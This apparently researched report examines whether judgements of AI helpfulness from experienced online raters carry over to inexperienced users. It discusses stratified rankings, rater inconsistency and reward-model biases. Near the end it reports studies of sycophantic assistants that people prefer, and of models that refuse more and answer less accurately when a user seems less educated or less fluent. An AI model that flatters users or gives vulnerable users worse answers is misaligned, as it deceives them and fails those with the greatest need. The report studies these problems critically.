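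Fragmentary requests may come from experienced users as well as beginners. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that users had chosen to share publicly. The share of prompts that left the requested action unstated rose by 14.9 percentage points, and fragments became more common. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that people have learned how much the system can infer. They did not follow the same people over time, so a change in who shares conversations could also have contributed.

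A short request is a poor sign of inexperience. An experienced user may paste in an error message with no question because they know how the assistant usually responds and will correct it if it guesses wrong. A beginner may write an equally short message without knowing that anything is missing or that they can reply.

Some designers try to save people from typing. Li and colleagues' retirement-community chatbot has buttons for common topics, such as today's dining menu, and offers three follow-up questions to click after each choice. Two residents had successfully tested an earlier prototype and asked for larger text and voice input. Buttons work well for topics the designers anticipated but don't help with other problems.

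### One need in two messages: an invented example

Suppose Rosa and Daniel, an office worker, each receive a text from their clinic with a link to their blood test results. The website requires a code, but none arrives.

Daniel writes, "My clinic texted me a link to my blood test results. The site wants a six-digit verification code but I never get one. My number is correct. How do I get in?" An assistant can immediately suggest that he request a new code, check his blocked messages, or call the clinic.

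Rosa writes: "doctor sent me a thing and it wont let me in it wants the number". She has the same need, but the assistant has far less to go on:

| Rosa's words | Likely meaning | What the assistant doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| "doctor" | Her clinic | Whether the message really came from there |
| "a thing" | A text message with a link | Whether it is an email or a letter, and what it is about |
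| "wont let me in" | A login page | Whether she is stuck on a website, in an app or at the phone's lock screen |
| "the number" | A verification code | Whether the page wants a patient number, a date of birth or a bank card number |

If the assistant guesses correctly, it could give Rosa the same steps as Daniel, though she may not know what a verification code is. If the page requires her patient number, those steps are useless. If the message is a scam and "the number" is her bank card number, helping her get in could cost her money.

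The assistant doesn't need to ask about every row of the table. It should ask something Rosa can answer by looking at the screen, such as "What words are written next to the empty box?", rather than which login method the portal uses. The reply should also tell her not to enter any bank details, and that she can call the clinic on the number from an old letter and ask for her results, so that she can get them even if she never writes back.

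## Do different groups of people judge the same answers differently?

An evaluator could collect requests from people like Rosa and still score the answers wrongly, because she may prefer different answers than raters do. Researchers have found that older and younger people rank AI models somewhat differently, and in the most detailed comparison, age made more difference than ethnicity or politics. But knowing someone's age or schooling helps little in predicting which answer they will pick, and people often change their choice when asked again.

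Most of these studies recruited raters online, so they compare groups of internet users and can't show what people who are offline would prefer.

### How HUMAINE compares models

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, describe HUMAINE, an evaluation in which 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compared 28 AI models. All the participants came from Prolific and earned £9 an hour. The researchers recruited separately for 22 groups, or strata: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. One person could belong to several strata.

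Participants picked their own topic and typed into a single box, which sent each message to two unnamed models at once. They had to keep going for at least three turns, and the median conversation had six. Then they chose the better model, or a tie, on five questions:

- task performance and reasoning
- communication style
- how smoothly the model kept up with the conversation
- trust, ethics and safety
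- the overall winner

The first four came from a pilot study in which 514 Americans rated models on 30 scales. Many of those ratings rose and fell together, so Petrova and colleagues merged them.

Compared with Arena, HUMAINE has two clear advantages. The evaluators know who is voting, and nobody can vote after a single glance.

### From votes to a ranking for each group

HUMAINE's statistical model extends the Bradley–Terry formula. It gives every AI model a baseline skill, θ, for each of the five questions. It then adds adjustments, u, for the rater's age group, ethnic group and political group. For a particular rater, model A's lead over model B is:

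η = (θA − θB) + (uA − uB) / √3

uA is the sum of A's three adjustments for that rater, and dividing by √3 keeps them from outweighing the baseline just because there are three. The age adjustments average zero across the age groups, and the same is true for ethnicity and politics, so a model with a positive adjustment for young raters must have a negative one for at least one other age group.

The lead then determines the chance of each result:

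P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

The number ν describes how readily people call a tie on that question. The remaining probability goes to B.

Suppose A has a baseline skill of 0.3 and B has 0.1. A's age adjustments are +0.2 for the youngest group, 0 for the middle group and −0.2 for the oldest, while B's are −0.15, 0 and +0.15. Ethnicity and politics make no difference, and ν is 0.22. These invented numbers give:

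| Age | A's lead | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 0.40 | 63% | 9% | 28% |
| 35–54 | 0.20 | 54% | 10% | 36% |
| 55 and over | 0.00 | 45% | 10% | 45% |

The calculation assumes that adjustments are small and departs from that assumption only as far as the votes require. This makes a few unusual votes less likely to be mistaken for the preferences of a whole generation.

The last step is post-stratification, which weights the adjustments by each group's share of the population in the census. If 30% of adults were in the youngest group, 30% in the middle and 40% in the oldest, A's overall lead in the example would shrink from 0.20 to 0.18. A would still rank above B, even though the over-55s don't prefer it. Weighting gives older people their proper share of the average, but finding out what they prefer requires looking at their own ranking.

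On the leaderboard, a model earns one point for a win and half a point for a tie. Its score is the expected total from one comparison with each of the other 27 models.

### What changed with age

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups.

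Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, shows the age effect most clearly. It ranked first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the opposite pattern, ranking first in the older groups in both countries.

This is evidence that helpfulness scores partly carry over between groups. Someone choosing an assistant for older people could have picked the right model by following the overall ranking. But if all the raters had been young Americans, the same person would have picked Magistral instead.

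Older people also called more ties. The share of ties on the overall question rose from 9.7% in the youngest group to 12.5% in the oldest. On task performance it rose from 32% to 39%, while on communication style it stayed between 17% and 20% across ages. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older users find it harder to tell the models apart on task performance. That may be right, though older people may also just be more willing to say that two answers are equally good.

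### How far to trust the age result

Rankings can exaggerate differences in taste between groups. Below the top few places in HUMAINE, many models were too close for the data to separate, so a slight difference in taste could move a model several places.

But chance alone probably doesn't explain the age result. The strata were similar in size (1,848 to 2,636 comparisons each), so random error should have moved models about as far for age as for ethnicity and politics. Even if the shifts for ethnicity and politics were entirely random error, error of that size would explain only about half of the shift for age.

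A more serious problem is that participants chose their own topics. If older people asked more about health and younger people more about sport, a model could rank lower among older people because it was worse at answering health questions. HUMAINE's headline figures therefore can't separate differences in what people asked from differences in how they judged the answers.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, avoided this problem by having everyone rate answers from the same set of 1,761 pairs of requests and answers. Their 1,095 participants, recruited through Prolific in the US and Germany, each rated five answers for helpfulness and four other qualities. Of age, gender, politics, ethnicity and country, only age predicted helpfulness ratings. People aged 51 to 60 rated answers as 40.6% less helpful than the youngest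 group did, though given the type of statistical model, this figure probably refers to the odds of giving a higher rating.

So age can matter even when the answers are the same. But the requests all concerned gender, and the answers came from an old model without safety training. A strict rater may also give every answer a lower mark but still prefer the same one as everyone else, which would leave the ranking unchanged.

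*Creativity Benchmark* (2025), however, found that people aged 25 to 64 gave broadly consistent ratings when comparing models on marketing tasks. The youngest and oldest groups seemed to differ more, but each supplied fewer than 200 comparisons, and GPT-4o came first in both.

### Age, education and experience

HUMAINE did not stratify by education or digital experience, the two most obvious differences between Rosa and the rater pool. Petrova and colleagues list education among the factors they would like to add.

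Education may well affect how people judge answers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined the qualities people request when they describe the AI they want. Gender, education and cultural region predicted these requests most consistently, while age and familiarity with language models did so only occasionally. People with graduate or professional degrees asked more often for truthfulness and prudence, and less often for politeness or friendship. Requests are different evidence from votes on answers, since someone may ask for truthfulness and then choose the friendlier answer.

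Age groups can also differ in their experience with language models. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 47 of 56 younger participants had used one before, compared with 9 of 74 older participants. If these two groups preferred different answers, a researcher could not tell whether the cause was age or experience.

Prolific has the opposite problem. Hardly anyone there is new to chatbots, so HUMAINE's over-55s were probably mostly existing users. Their votes are evidence of what older users like, which may not be what Rosa would like, since she is not yet a user.

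Beginners may be more generous raters, but the evidence is slight. In *Data Discovery using LLMs* (2025), people who had little experience with language models rated the model's performance higher than experienced people did after using it to search for data. The suggested explanation is that the results pleasantly surprised them. But if beginners are equally generous to every model, their generosity won't affect which of two models they vote for.

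HUMAINE's quality control may also have made the sample less like Rosa. An AI checker read messages as people typed them, warned those who sent single words, repeated themselves or jumped between unrelated topics, and removed them after three warnings. This is a sensible way to screen out people who click through for the money, but a beginner who doesn't know what to type can look the same, and may take the first warning as proof that chatbots are not for them. This is an inference, because Petrova and colleagues do not report who received warnings. They removed fewer than 1.6% of participants, so the removals themselves can hardly have changed the rankings.

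All three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to the kind of carefully recruited participants they conclude evaluators need. That is a reason to check their work, and they have published the data so that others can.

### How much does a person's group explain?

Several studies of how people rate texts seem to contradict HUMAINE. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) examined ten datasets of people's judgments of qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. Facts about the rater, including age, gender and, in some datasets, attitudes and habits, explained at most 10.6% of the variation in ratings in any dataset. For comparison, such facts explained about 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. Much of the remaining variation in ratings depended on which text people were rating, but between 25% and 70%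 of the variation was unexplained by either the text or the rater's recorded characteristics.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tried to predict individual people's ratings. They trained a language model on 147,297 ratings in which 2,614 people, nearly all American, judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. For raters in the training data, the model's predictions improved a little when it was given their age, gender, race and education, and much more when it was given their ID number. The demographic details made almost no difference for raters who were not in the training data.

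They also found that demographics had helped with familiar raters mainly when a rater's combination of characteristics was unique. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would. The model had learned the habits of these individual raters and could not apply them to other people like them.

These results and HUMAINE's can both be right. For example, if 55% of younger raters and 45% of older raters prefer A to B, A wins among the younger raters and B among the older ones. But if the two groups are the same size, knowing a rater's age lets you guess their choice correctly only 55% of the time, barely better than chance, and age explains just 1% of the variation in choices.

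An evaluator who wants to know which assistant older people prefer on average therefore needs older raters. But Rosa's age is a poor predictor of what she will prefer, and an assistant that gave everyone over 60 the same kind of answer would suit many of them badly.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

Researchers have long disagreed about whether demographics matter to ratings, partly for statistical reasons. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed datasets of offensive and hateful language. In one of them, 262 people supplied 13,036 ratings, about 50 each. If a few of the older raters happen to be severe, their hundreds of severe ratings will make older people in general look severe.

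Maurer and colleagues corrected for this by giving each rater a personal baseline. With this correction, no rater characteristic had a reliable effect by itself in the two datasets they analysed in full, but combinations of rater characteristics and features of the text did. For instance, the presence of hateful words affected older people's ratings of offensiveness more than younger people's.

This criticism applies less to HUMAINE, whose participants made about one comparison each on average, so no small group could dominate the results. Ali and colleagues included personal baselines in their analysis, and the age effect on helpfulness remained.

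The finding about combinations seems more important for helpfulness. Digital experience probably makes little difference to how people judge an answer about the capital of France, but it could make a large difference when only one of two answers relies on digital conventions. An average over all requests would hide this. None of the studies here tested for it, though it would be easy to test with pairs of answers like the portal and the ticket office in the bus-pass example.

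### People can only choose from what they see

Groups may also seem to judge answers alike because the answers themselves are similar. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using samples that matched each country's population on characteristics including age and education. For each everyday request, people chose between four answers, and the researchers had selected three of these to express different values. For example, one reply to someone grieving might draw on faith and another might not.

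People within each country differed widely in their preferences. But when 21 AI models answered the same requests in English, their answers clustered around secular values and self-expression and matched only 41% of people's preferences. In 60% to 80% of cases, none of four answers from a model expressed traditional values or put security first.

A rater who wants such an answer can't vote for it, and the same must be true of practical advice. If both models tell Rosa to log in to the portal, her vote can show only which portal instructions she dislikes less. If she and a commuter chose the same answer, that would be weak evidence that they want the same thing.

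Still, people from different groups have a good deal in common. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated answers for PRISM two years earlier. Participants preferred a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings to the original model. A version that also adapted to each person's own past ratings did only marginally better. For these experienced, returning participants, most of the benefit came from preferences they shared with others or from patterns tied to the request.

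### Raters also disagree with themselves

Comparisons between groups assume that each rater has a preference to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often don't have one. Psychologists and pollsters have known for decades that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever catches their attention.

In PRISM, where scores run up to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had rated. In about 20% of these pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated a standard greeting in reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, perhaps because a greeting contains nothing to have a preference about.

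*PluriHarms* (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful various requests to an AI would be, and found that demographic and psychological traits combine to shape these ratings. When Ghafouri and colleagues later removed the least consistent raters from the dataset, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency did not cancel out.

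The 18.6% figure concerns harm. It doesn't measure how many helpfulness ratings are wrong or show that the new verdicts were better. Removing raters at random would also flip some close decisions. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

For ordinary chat answers, the most direct evidence comes from a much smaller study. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten ChatGPT users compared pairs of answers to their own questions, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

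A 68% match rate is what we would expect if each person had a fixed favourite and picked it 80% of the time. Two choices by the same person would match if both were the favourite (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%) or neither was (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), for a total of 68%. Even someone who knew every rater's true favourite could then predict only 80% of their votes, which is one reason demographics predict so few.

This instability also makes groups look more alike than they are. If 70% of younger people and 30% of older people truly favoured A, an evaluator would observe about 62% and 38%, so a real gap of 40 points would appear to be 24.

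People may not notice when someone reverses their choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people on Prolific to choose between AI answers and then explain their choices. Four times per person, the next page showed the answer they had rejected and said they had picked it. In 91% of these cases they didn't object, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. This suggests that many of the choices mattered little to them, though it doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary, because people could have had a good reason and forgotten it a minute later.

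Instructions also make a large difference to how much people agree. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Agreement averaged 73.9% in the group asked for their personal feelings, 72.5% in the group given only a short definition, and 93.7% in the group given detailed guidelines.

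A developer can therefore get raters to agree by telling them how to judge answers. If Rosa joined a rater pool and had to follow a long guide to what counts as helpful, her votes would mostly reflect the guide.

### What a first-time user's vote is worth

None of these studies repeatedly tested first-time chatbot users. Their choices are probably less stable than those of regular users, because people tend to form preferences about unfamiliar things on the spot. Rosa might choose the numbered list about her bus pass on Monday because it looks official, then choose the two sentences about the ticket office on Thursday because she remembers where the office is.

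The available evidence gives this guess only limited support. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, psychological and behavioural traits explained little or none of the differences in consistency between raters. But those raters had all managed to complete an online study, so the finding may not extend to beginners.

If beginners choose less consistently, an evaluator could easily misread their votes. Suppose 70% of them prefer the ticket-office answer, but each picks their favourite only 60% of the time. The ticket-office answer would then get 54% of the votes, and the evaluator might conclude that beginners hardly care which answer they get, even though 70% of them prefer the same one.

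More raters would help to establish that 54% is above half, but they would not restore the missing 16 points. To restore them, the evaluator has to show some people the same pair twice and measure how often they change their minds. Throwing out inconsistent raters, a common shortcut, would be risky because it could remove the people the evaluator set out to recruit and keep the beginners who already behave most like regular users.

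Repeated questions may not reveal that raters understand "helpful" differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that it may mean informative to one rater, comforting to another and practical to a third, and that each can apply their own meaning consistently. Rosa might choose the numbered list every time because she thinks she is being asked which answer looks more thorough. It would be better to ask her which answer she could use to renew her pass, and then have her explain what she would do first.

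## When does helpfulness learned from one group fail to carry over to another?

A reward model trained on experienced raters' judgements can be wrong about Rosa for three reasons. Her requests may differ in content or phrasing from those the raters saw (a shift in requests). She may prefer a different answer to the same request (a shift in judgements). Or she may like the same answer as the raters but not benefit from it (a gap between rating and benefit).

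As with HUMAINE, votes on people's own requests can't separate the first two, and votes alone can't reveal the third. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to change one thing at a time:

| Failure | Keep the same | Change | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in requests | The raters | Whose requests the assistant answers | A model that does well on one group's requests does badly on the other's |
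| Shift in judgements | The requests and answers | Who chooses | The groups choose different answers |
| Gap between rating and benefit | The people and the answers | Count finished tasks instead of votes | The answer with more votes leads to fewer renewed bus passes |

Experienced users can also like answers that don't help them. This becomes a problem for carry-over when it happens more often in one group than in another. For example, Daniel and Rosa might both like the numbered list about the bus pass, but only Daniel manages to renew his pass with it.

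Most of the evidence below comes from contractors and paid survey participants, who are all online.

### One score for two groups

Suppose people ask what to do about a phone that has run out of storage. Answer A is a terse line about clearing caches and offloading apps. Answer B explains in everyday words what to tap. In this invented example, experienced users prefer A 70% of the time, and inexperienced users prefer it 20% of the time.

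If a share p of the raters is inexperienced, A wins 0.70 − 0.50p of the comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a win rate of w corresponds to a score difference of ln(w / (1 − w)):

| Who votes | Inexperienced share | A wins | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced users only | 0% | 70% | +0.85 |
| The rater pool | 5% | 67.5% | +0.73 |
| An even split of votes | 40% | 50% | 0 |
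| The target population | 50% | 45% | −0.20 |
| Inexperienced users only | 100% | 20% | −1.39 |

The reward model learns from the rater pool, so it puts A ahead of B by 0.73, although the target population prefers B. The model would put B ahead only if more than 40% of the raters were inexperienced.

Switching to B serves users better overall but serves experienced users worse. If everyone gets A, 70% of experienced users and 20% of inexperienced users get the answer they would choose, or 45% overall. If everyone gets B, the figures are 30% and 80%, or 55% overall. Giving A to experienced users and B to inexperienced users would raise the overall figure to 75%, but choosing by one pooled score per answer gives both groups the same answer when they send the same request.

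Reinforcement learning can then exaggerate the majority's preference. Developers commonly balance the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a number β sets the weight of the penalty. If the starting model writes A and B equally often, the best trade-off is to write A with probability:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB) / β))

With a score difference of 0.73 and β = 1, the assistant writes A 67.5% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred A. With β = 0.2, it writes A 97% of the time and B only 3%, even though about a third of the raters preferred B.

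*PAFO* (2026) describes the same problem in real preference data, where a reward model trained on a mixture of groups tends to learn the preferences of whichever group supplies most of the records. Pooled training can distinguish full agreement from an even split, because full agreement produces a large score difference and an even split produces none. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) therefore goes slightly too far in arguing that it can't. But a difference near zero could mean either that nobody cares which answer they get or that two groups care a great deal and disagree.

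A pooled reward model may do better in practice than in the example, because its input includes the request as well as the answer. If inexperienced people word their requests differently, the model can learn to score B higher for requests like theirs, a possibility Kirk and colleagues raise for pooled training in general. But 5% of a rater pool may not provide enough examples for the model to learn this.

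### How OpenAI tested InstructGPT on new raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether InstructGPT had learned only the tastes of the contractors who trained it. OpenAI hired more raters through the same two suppliers. These held-out raters had produced none of the training data and did not take the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model OpenAI had started from, about as often as the original raters did.

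The researchers also split their training raters into five groups. They trained a reward model on the choices of four groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been left out once. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices of raters they had not been trained on, slightly below the 72.4% for raters they had. Training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted a new rater's choices nearly as well as another rater's choices would.

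So a developer can probably replace one group of online contractors with another and get much the same assistant. But if the developer hires both groups the same way, comparing them tests only whether helpfulness carries over within one kind of pool. In the phone-storage example, a reward model that always favours A would correctly predict 70% of the choices of any new group of experienced raters. It would pass this test with no loss of accuracy, yet correctly predict only about 20% of inexperienced users' choices.

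The five-group test was narrower than the held-out test because everyone in it had passed OpenAI's screening. Ouyang and colleagues describe the held-out test as preliminary and say broader groups of users need further study.

In both tests, the requests differed little from those in training. They came from customers who were absent from the training data but had used the same developer tools. OpenAI also told raters to skip a request if the task was very unclear. This avoids arbitrary votes, but it would probably have removed messages like Rosa's "it wants the number", along with any chance to learn that the best answer is a follow-up question.

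Another OpenAI comparison suggests that the mix of requests can matter a great deal. OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks, using about a million examples from each, and compared them with a model trained to imitate contractors' answers to about 13,000 requests. On requests from OpenAI's customers, the FLAN version had a win rate of 30% against this model, and the T0 version 27%.

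Ouyang and colleagues note that academic datasets favour tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Some of the difference may also reflect style, because the winning model imitated answers written by contractors, and contractors also did the judging.

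### Lists, length and jargon

Reward models' style preferences can differ from those of the people they stand in for. To measure this, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite answers, changing one feature at a time to make them longer, more like a list, more technical, vaguer or more flattering. For example, the technical version of some exercise advice changed "healthy blood pressure" to "hemodynamic homeostasis". GPT-4o then rewrote each altered answer to remove the added feature, so that both versions being compared had been rewritten.

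Four reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The first measure, called skew, is the share of pairs in which the altered answer got the higher score:

| Altered answer | Reward models scored it higher | People preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| More like a list | 89.5% | About as often |
| Longer | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| More technical | 47.5% | 20.9% |

The vaguer answer also scored higher in about 61% of pairs. The second measure, miscalibration, is the share of pairs in which a reward model's choice differed from the majority choice of the three people. It averaged 39.4% across the five features and was above 50% for jargon and vagueness.

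When two answers differed mainly in jargon, the reward models' scores did not help predict which one people preferred. If the models' choices were unrelated to people's choices, the two would still conflict in only about 49% of pairs, given the percentages in the table.

The training data may explain some of this. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the records behind these reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Answers with jargon may often have been better in other ways, but a reward model can learn to reward the jargon instead of what made them better.

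Reward models and people agreed most closely about lists, conflicting in only about 15% of pairs. The preference for lists is hardly a bias by this measure, but the measure depends on who did the judging. For every feature except vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves, the judges were Prolific participants in the United States and the United Kingdom who had passed the site's assessment for AI work.

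Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test inexperienced readers, so Rosa could still be stuck at the first item of a list that all three judges preferred. The case against the reward models is stronger for jargon, because even people qualified for AI work usually rejected the technical version, and inexperienced readers would probably reject it at least as often.

### Whose opinions do reward models match?

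*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested whose opinions reward models match. Seven reward models, all free to download, scored the possible answers to Pew Research Center survey questions on subjects such as politics, science and personal relationships. Elle converted each question's scores into percentages and compared them with how 60 groups of Americans had answered.

The closest match was with people from the American South who had less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. The ranking was fairly similar across the seven models.

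This is surprising if you expect reward models to share the views of educated raters. A possible technical reason is that the reward model gives all the possible answers similar scores. The percentages would then be nearly even, and would best match the group whose own answers are most evenly spread. This is a guess, but it would also explain why people with extreme views matched poorly.

The survey respondents gave their own opinions and did not judge AI answers, so this was not a test of inexperienced readers either. A reward model could match Rosa's political views perfectly and still favour instructions she can't follow.

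### Training on one group and testing on another

The most direct way to detect a shift in judgements is to train a model on one group's ratings and test it on another's. Ali and colleagues did the first half. They trained separate models on the feedback of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, using the same number of ratings from each group, and then scored the models on toxicity and emotional awareness.

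Models trained on liberals' ratings did 5.0 percentage points better than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Training on White rather than Black participants' ratings gave a 4.7-point advantage, and training on women's rather than men's gave 3.4 points. So the choice of raters changes the assistant, though modestly here. But Ali and colleagues did not test carry-over, which would require asking whether conservatives disliked the model trained on liberals' ratings. They also left out age, the only trait that had predicted helpfulness ratings in their survey, because it had no consistent effect on the two qualities they were testing.

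*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) comes closer to a full test by training a model to predict how offensive people find texts, without using data from certain groups, including people over 50 and people from Brazil. The model predicted individual and group ratings better for the people left out than for those included, but it did worse at predicting ratings for the population as a whole. This is encouraging evidence that judgements can carry over to older people. But digital experience matters much less to whether a text is offensive than to whether instructions are usable.

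In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models can follow preferences conveyed in the request. They generated four answers to each request in different styles, then rewrote the request so that only one of the four was suitable. The best of 24 reward models picked that answer 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Zhou and Li constructed these preferences rather than collecting them from different groups of people. Still, a reward model that often misses a need the request was written to convey is unlikely to do better with Rosa's messages, which contain fewer clues.

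Carry-over also seems to depend on whether the training data covers the right comparisons. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets and tested them on the same set. They did well only if their training data adequately covered the kinds of comparisons in the test and they separated good answers from bad ones by a wide enough margin. Another reward model supplied the correct choices for the test, so the test measured carry-over between datasets, not between groups of people.

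Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, studied activations, the numbers a language model computes while processing an answer. They compared the average activations for answers that people had chosen with those for answers people had rejected. On standard preference datasets, the two averages were up to 40% further apart after the developer had trained the model to be an assistant. On PRISM, whose raters came from many countries, the averages were closer together after this training, and in some cases the difference vanished.

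They conclude that assistants are poor judges for people outside the mainstream. That may be true, but the difference between two averages doesn't measure how many judgements were wrong.

No one has yet trained a reward model for helpfulness on experienced users' choices and tested it on beginners' choices, so there are no measurements to compare with the 70% and 20% in the phone-storage example.

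### Liking an answer without benefiting from it

A test that only compares votes would still miss answers that people like but can't use. Health information is a good place to look for these because researchers can check what readers understood. *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and Leroy, 2025) found that people rated summaries written by language models and by humans similarly, but understood the human-written ones better.

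Ratings and understanding can also rise together. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ReLay*, had 50 Americans without medical training read three expert-written summaries of health research. For three other pieces of research, the participants first asked a chatbot questions, and it then wrote a summary based on those questions. They understood the chatbot's summaries better and rated them higher.

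Participants may have learned some of what they later got right from the chat itself. Practice could also have helped, because everyone read the expert-written summaries first. The participants, who came from Prolific, were not beginners. About a third used AI every day, and all of them answered a question about health statistics correctly.

People may choose an assistant for reasons other than its usefulness. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to three assistants: a sycophantic one, which flatters and agrees with the user, a neutral one, and a challenging one. The sycophantic assistant was the one that 54.6% most wanted to continue with. These people often said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than those who chose the others to say that their choice gave the most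 useful advice.

Kirk and colleagues found that models trained on people's preferences became more sycophantic and wrote longer answers, and that people rewarded both. The odds that a participant would choose a model's first answer rose by 57% with each additional 100 characters. A longer answer may contain more useful detail, but it is also more to get through for someone who reads slowly on a small phone.

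These studies don't show whether the gap between rating and benefit is wider for inexperienced people. It could be wider because someone who has never renewed a pass online has less experience to help them predict which instructions will work. But it could be narrower for answers that are obviously unusable, since Rosa would notice the word "upload" before a commuter would.

### When carry-over should succeed

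Helpfulness should carry over best when both groups need the same things. In PRISM-X, the advantage of the model trained on everyone's pooled ratings was no smaller in conversations about emotional wellbeing, which was not an assigned topic in the training conversations. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models with no information about the user still picked the answer that suited that user 70–75% of the time, against 50% by chance. Many users' personal requirements included clear structure and practical advice, which reward models already score highly.

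PRISM-X also provides rare evidence about people who started as beginners. When participants gave the original ratings in 2023, 19.4% of them (about 100 people) had never used a language model. By 2025, only 2.1% still hadn't. Yet 92% of all participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences. This suggests that experience doesn't overturn what people say they want, though people readily agree with their own earlier words and the 92% is not specific to the former beginners. A general wish for honest or friendly AI also has little to do with whether someone can complete a practical task, such as finding the right menu.

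Answers that anyone can check should also carry over well. The ticket office's opening hours are the same for Rosa and Daniel, so a rater who looks them up is checking the answer for both. But the rater is checking only whether the answer is correct, and a correct answer doesn't help Rosa if it's a link to a timetable in a format her phone can't open.

When users' needs differ, the assistant has to adapt to each person, and a description of the person may not be enough. Kirk and colleagues gave some models a profile of the user, based on demographics or a summary of past preferences. Participants chose these models' opening answers 17.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the same kind of model without a profile, largely because the profiled models wrote shorter answers. Elle found that telling reward models which demographic group to represent did not reliably bring their opinions closer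 to that group's.

Adapting to what people know may work better, but there is very little evidence from novices. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), four novices compared ordinary answers with answers adapted to their level of expertise, and preferred the adapted ones. Each judged answers to only three or four of their own questions, all chosen from cases where the assistant had already been helpful. The set was small partly because some novices' questions were too ambiguous for either version to answer well.

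When a question is ambiguous, the assistant can ask what the user wants instead of guessing. In the phone-storage example, it could ask, "Would you like the short version, or shall I go through it one step at a time?" An experienced user loses a few seconds, and an inexperienced one gets the step-by-step answer (B) without anyone having to predict their preferences from age or education.

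## Do AI systems give worse answers to people who seem less educated or less fluent?

Some do, but the worst results come from models released in 2024. One leading model from that year refused more questions, and got more of them wrong, when they came with a biography of a foreigner with little schooling. A large test of newer models on health questions found almost no refusals, but people whose wording suggests little knowledge or weak English still get somewhat less complete or less accurate answers from newer models.

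Nearly all the users in these experiments are invented. Researchers wrote a biography or reworded a question and sent it to a model. The results show how models respond to signs of little schooling or weak English, but the quality of answers real people get may differ.

### The biography experiment

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short first-person biographies before multiple-choice questions. They used 1,000 science exam questions from the SciQ dataset and 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. They ran each test four times on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small version of Llama 3, and also asked the questions with no biography.

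The biographies varied in education, fluency in English and country. For the cleanest comparison, the researchers wrote four with very similar language and identical hobbies, so that only schooling and country differed. The models answered these percentages correctly:

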